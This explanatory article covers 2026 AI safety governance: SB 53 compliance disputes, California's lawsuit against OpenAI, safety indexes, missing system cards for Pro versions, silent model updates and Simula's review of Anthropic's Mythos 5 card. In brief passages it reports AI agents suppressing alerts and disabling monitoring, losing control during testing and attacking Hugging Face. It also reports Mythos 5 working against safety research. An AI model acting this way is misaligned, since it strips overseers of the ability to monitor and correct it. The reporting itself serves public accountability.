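Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the framework ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if it was, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. This seems the critics' best point. SB 53 lets a developer write its own rules and change them, so OpenAI could have amended the sentence beforehand. If a company can instead explain what a rule meant in the same document that announces a model's release, the legal duty to follow the framework becomes much weaker.

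The Midas Project made a second accusation in September 2026, which is easier to check. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy SB 53, promising to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra mention no tiers. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It said its foundation was the Preparedness Framework, which it had used to assess these models, and that the newer document explained how its practices fit specific regulations. But The Midas Project says the older framework has no category for loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 requires public summaries of a large developer's risk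 assessments, so a reader should be able to find some account of the risk of loss of control.

### What California did

In February the California Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating GPT-5.3-Codex. Its known action against OpenAI since then concerns a different event, the July hack of Hugging Face. The office opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The office sued the company on 16 November.

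The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The case may therefore never decide whether OpenAI was entitled to read its framework as it did in February.

The lawsuit does make related claims. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its own internal policies, and told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since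 the incident.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models, so the hack does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex needed the disputed safeguards, though it makes the dispute look less like a technicality. In February, OpenAI wrote that its monitoring of internal use happened after the fact and could not stop a model from subverting other safeguards. In October, according to Boone, it reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

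### The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, had seven outside experts grade nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. For risk assessment, which covers dangerous-capability evaluations and outside testing, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+. Meta got a D+, xAI got a D-, and the other four companies failed.

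The leading companies look better on elicitation than they did in Stein-Perlman's account. They now document their methods, which include testing "helpful-only" versions of a model, trained not to refuse requests, and giving models software tools for long tasks. They also explain more in the biology sections of their reports. OpenAI reported GPT-5.5's scores alongside thresholds it had set in advance. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether Claude Opus 4.7 could help make known weapons, and applied the stronger protections anyway. Meta likewise could not rule out that Muse Spark could contribute substantially to a biological or chemical attack, and relied on safeguards. By contrast, xAI published scores for Grok 4.1 without assigning a risk level, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral reported no biological evaluations of their flagship models.

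The index finds that thresholds are rarely quantitative, so the public has little idea what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. Some decisions also now rely less on tests that an outsider could repeat. To decide whether Opus 4.7 could automate AI research, Anthropic used a measure of how fast capabilities were improving and a senior official's judgement of how the model performed in the company's daily work, rather than its task-based tests. This evidence may well be more informative than a saturated test, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

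The reviewers also found that no company had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model. Such a trial compares how well people carry out a dangerous task with and without the model's help, so it is the most direct way to address the question that o3's test scores left open. Almost no company had obtained an independent review of its evaluations. At OpenAI, outside testers finished their work only after staff had been using the model widely.

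The index also has limits. The experts chose how to weigh the evidence, and their individual grades are confidential. They relied mainly on what the companies had published or said in a survey, and the institute acknowledges it had to assume official reports were truthful.

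## GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Mythos 5: can outsiders match a report to the model?

A safety report is of little use to someone who can't tell which product it describes. On 5 March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the slower, much more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro. It listed Pro as a separate model in its API, which developers use to connect their own software to a model. But the introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published the same day, names only GPT-5.4 Thinking.

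### A product without its own card

Mahajan and a co-author complained in *The current SOTA [state-of-the-art] model was released without safety evals* (2026) that OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 Pro without publishing any safety tests, though it was probably the world's best model for several risky kinds of work, including biological research. OpenAI had published some capability scores for the model, including 83.3% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 77.1% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 68.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The two critics inferred from scores like these that GPT-5.4 Pro would also lead on tests of virology.

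They had noticed the problem by accident. While testing an earlier generation, they spent $6,000 running biology questions on GPT-5.2 Pro when they had meant to use GPT-5.2 Thinking. Pro did surprisingly well, but when they looked for official results to compare, they found none. The introduction to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, names only the Instant and Thinking versions. They thought catastrophic misuse of GPT-5.4 Pro was "highly unlikely", largely because OpenAI's filters also protected it.

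After readers commented, they added a prominent correction. They wrote that OpenAI had released Pro versions without their own system cards since at least o3-pro, and that other people had already complained about it. They also wrote that Pro was "probably just fancy scaffolding", meaning extra software that runs the same model on a problem several times in parallel and picks the best answer. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card describes gpt-5-thinking-pro in roughly this way, as gpt-5-thinking with a setting that uses more computation. The company therefore considered its safety results for the ordinary version "strong proxies" for Pro and did not rerun those tests.

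The reasoning, as one reader explained it, is that customers can build something close to Pro by asking the ordinary version the same question many times, so that version is safe to release only if it is also safe when used with software that does this. The argument holds only if testers give the ordinary version about as much computation as Pro uses, which is the elicitation problem that AI Lab Watch had raised.

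OpenAI has also made an exception to its own rule by testing the Pro version of GPT-5 on biology, because parallel computation can raise some scores and gpt-5-thinking was already near the High threshold. That is a sensible criterion, but Mahajan and the co-author found no public statement of whether OpenAI had applied it to GPT-5.4 Pro. Whether it did may not have mattered much for cybersecurity, since OpenAI already had High-level safeguards in place for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It matters more when a model is just below a threshold. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at High for AI self-improvement but not GPT-6.2 Sol. If Sol is close to that threshold, a version with extra computation could cross it.

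California's SB 53 probably doesn't settle whether a Pro version needs its own report. Extra computation doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), so it may not count as a change that requires a new report. The question will keep coming up, because OpenAI also planned a Pro version of GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web (2026).

OpenAI could cover such products by adding appendices to its system cards. It did this in late September 2026, when it added an appendix to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) about "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. A short appendix on each Pro version would answer most of the complaint, even if it only explained why OpenAI had not repeated the tests.

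### From the GPT-5 card to the API

Buyers can see that Pro is a separate product, but they often can't see when a company changes the system behind an existing name. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) use the term for undisclosed changes that materially affect how a system behaves. A company may retrain the model, rewrite the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's message), adjust a filter or send requests to a different model. Any of these changes can make published test results out of date.

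They scored nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, on 29 questions about what an outsider can learn from public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access. One person did the scoring. A co-author then checked whether the evidence, more than 270 entries, justified the scores, but did not score the companies again. The average score was 16.4 out of 37. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8.

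The answers to individual questions are more revealing than the totals.

| Practice | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Uses dated or versioned model names in the API | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents a way to request one fixed snapshot | 5 |
| Lists which snapshot each general name currently refers to | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it tested | 1, partially |
| Lets outsiders confirm that the served model is the tested one | 0 |

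OpenAI's forty-page card for GPT-5 gives safety scores for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but OpenAI did not state which snapshot produced them. Developers using the API can request a fixed snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07. It is a good guess that the scores came from this snapshot, because OpenAI launched GPT-5 on the date in its name. Later snapshots are harder to match to the scores. ChatGPT users have even less information, because none of the seven companies that run both an API and a chatbot discloses which snapshot the chatbot uses.

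An API name can stay the same while the model behind it changes. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months. It recorded the changes in its release notes, but a developer who never read the notes could easily have missed them.

Anthropic was the only company that named the snapshot it had tested. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, it has documented API names that each refer to one fixed snapshot, and it states in the Opus 4.7 card that it tested the final released snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall give only partial credit because some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Taking the highest score is a cautious way to estimate what a model could do, and Anthropic should keep doing it. But it should label each figure with its snapshot, because readers can't tell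 which figures belong to the model that customers use.

Even then, readers would be relying on the company's word. The provider supplies the model name that the API returns, and an outsider can't check whether the weights, system prompt and filters behind it match the ones the company tested.

The study measures disclosure, not how often companies make silent changes. Abraham and Bucknall warn that a low score is not evidence of misconduct. Their evidence also predates the GPT-6 models, and OpenAI has since documented some updates quite openly. It keeps a dated change log in the GPT-6 Astra card and published a separate card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for an October update to those two models.

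### Scores from other versions

Companies usually print a new model's scores beside those of its predecessors, but the predecessors' scores don't always come from the versions tested in earlier reports. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), they come from "recent snapshots" and may differ slightly from the scores OpenAI first published. OpenAI gives a similar warning in the GPT-6 Astra card.

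Using the latest snapshots gives a fair comparison between the models available that day. But someone tracking safety over time may find two scores for the same older model and not know whether OpenAI changed the model or the test. Sometimes the first score was wrong. Nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised the model's results on HealthBench, a medical test, because it had misconfigured the original evaluations.

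Safeguards can change more than the model does. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, examined several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes them as having the same underlying checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) but different safeguards. One task asked for help evading the safety screening of synthetic DNA orders. With OpenAI's biological filters off, the first variant refused 2.1% of the requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them, also with the filters off. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused every request from the start.

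Within about three weeks, a tester could have reported a refusal rate of either 2% or 100% for a model called GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio describes the variants, so its readers can interpret both numbers.

### The Simula review of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model and a system card. In its launch announcement, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 showed a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to Opus 4.8's. It expects Fable 5 to behave similarly because the underlying model is the same. OpenAI had used much the same reasoning for GPT-5's Pro version.

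The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared this card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It reviewed the documents but did not test the models. According to its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal test software or proprietary methods, others on very large computing budgets or settings that the public API doesn't offer. When Simula published its findings, outsiders couldn't run any tests because Anthropic had shut down both models worldwide to comply with a US export-control directive.

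Anthropic did not release Mythos 5 publicly, so independent evaluators could not test it. They could test Fable 5, but its safeguards blocked some requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, explains that testers using the API could count each refusal as a failure or let the older Opus 4.8 answer instead. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, recorded Opus 4.8 taking over on roughly 8% of tasks. A score that includes those answers may be close to what customers experience, but it can't confirm Anthropic's figures for Fable 5 alone.

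More seriously, Simula says Anthropic made the model look safer than the evidence suggests. According to Simula, UK AISI tests reported in the card found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research, by which Simula means actively working against attempts to test and evaluate the model's own behaviour. Simula also lists weaker protection against prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads) and worse handling of self-harm. It says Anthropic disclosed these declines quietly, beneath a reassuring headline.

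That seems only partly fair. Anthropic does write in the card's summary that the models generally perform "similarly to our previous models" on harmful requests, user wellbeing and bias, but two sentences later it mentions regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. The sevenfold increase is harder to judge because Simula's article doesn't give the underlying rates. If the original rate was tiny, the new one may be tiny too. A model can also get much worse on one test while its average barely changes.

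Anthropic addressed the self-harm problem by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, which it says largely dealt with the issue. Developers who use the API write their own system prompts, so the weakness may remain in their products. Readers therefore need to know where the model will be used to judge how it handles self-harm.

Simula also criticised a safeguard that lowered the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. A hidden safeguard like this could distort an outside test, because the tester would mistake the weakened answers for the model's best work. Anthropic appears to have replaced it. In a later change log, Anthropic writes that its safeguard for requests about developing advanced language models now switches to an Opus model and is the same kind of safeguard as Fable 5's others.

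The reviewers also credited Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI and Google about how its models compared with competitors' and about contamination, where a model has seen test questions during training. However, Anthropic had stopped giving some details about contamination. Simula found similar safety regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and concluded that most of the problems are common across the industry.

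### Making the reports checkable

The easiest remedy is for companies to print the exact API name of the tested snapshot beside each result. This would fill the gap in the GPT-5 card without helping attackers. Covering chatbots would take more work because they may change often, but a company could still publish a dated list of the snapshots they use.

A content hash, a short code computed from a file, would make that name more precise because in practice any change to the file produces a different code. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, already identifies each deployment by its hash and keeps older versions available. Abraham and Bucknall point out that a tester who records the hash can later check that Replicate is serving an identical version. Publishing a hash should raise little concern about secrecy, since nobody can reconstruct a model from it.

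A hash would prove less for a closed model such as GPT-5, because outsiders don't have the files and would have to trust the company's calculation. But publishing one would still commit the company to a specific statement that a regulator could check later. A hash of the weights also wouldn't reflect changes elsewhere in the system. If SecureBio's variants had the same weights, the one that refused 2% of requests and the one that refused 100% would have had the same hash. Companies could include filters and system prompts in the hash, but then it would change with every small repair. Keeping all the old versions running would be expensive and let attackers exploit known weaknesses.

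Abraham and Bucknall suggest a more flexible rule, under which companies would log changes to filters, system prompts and similar components within a fixed period, but repeat the full evaluation only after a large change in capabilities or refusals. They would also have to update their documentation when the model's behaviour drifted on a standard set of prompts. This seems better than treating every update as a new model. However, companies would bear extra costs, and might learn to do well on the standard prompts while behaviour changed elsewhere. The proposal's numerical thresholds are only illustrations, so regulators would have to set the real ones, which is the hardest part.

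Independent testing would help with results that outsiders can't reproduce, but testers need permission. Six of the nine companies have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. Cohere explicitly forbids it, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses about competing products. Counting those clauses as restrictions is rather strict, since Artificial Analysis openly tests models covered by them. But in July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access under such a clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

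Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing in the public interest. To qualify, testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider. Companies could reasonably worry about competitors posing as researchers, and about biological tests that look just like misuse. The protection wouldn't give anyone access to an unreleased model like Mythos 5 or pay for the computation. Mahajan and a co-author want a team of one to three people to run standard safety tests whenever a company releases a major model without a substantial card. They expect cost to be the main obstacle.

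Auditors could check things that no outside tester can see. In December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December under a voluntary accord with the White House. An auditor with access to internal records could compare the tested snapshot, filters and system prompt with the ones in use, and confirm whether they match without publishing any of them. This would address the companies' concerns about secrecy and security better than the other remedies.

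The value of these audits will depend largely on what the companies ask their auditors to do, because an auditor could review a company's procedures without comparing a tested model with a deployed one. Minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline. The companies will also hire their own auditors, so readers will need to know who the auditors are and what they were allowed to see. Google withheld the names of its outside testers for months after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro.

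SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra four days after getting access, which suggests that useful outside checks can be quick. OpenAI supplied the updated variant before launch, and SecureBio then published under its own name the dates of its work and a description of the variants. Auditors could publish the same information about the version on sale and repeat the check after each major update.
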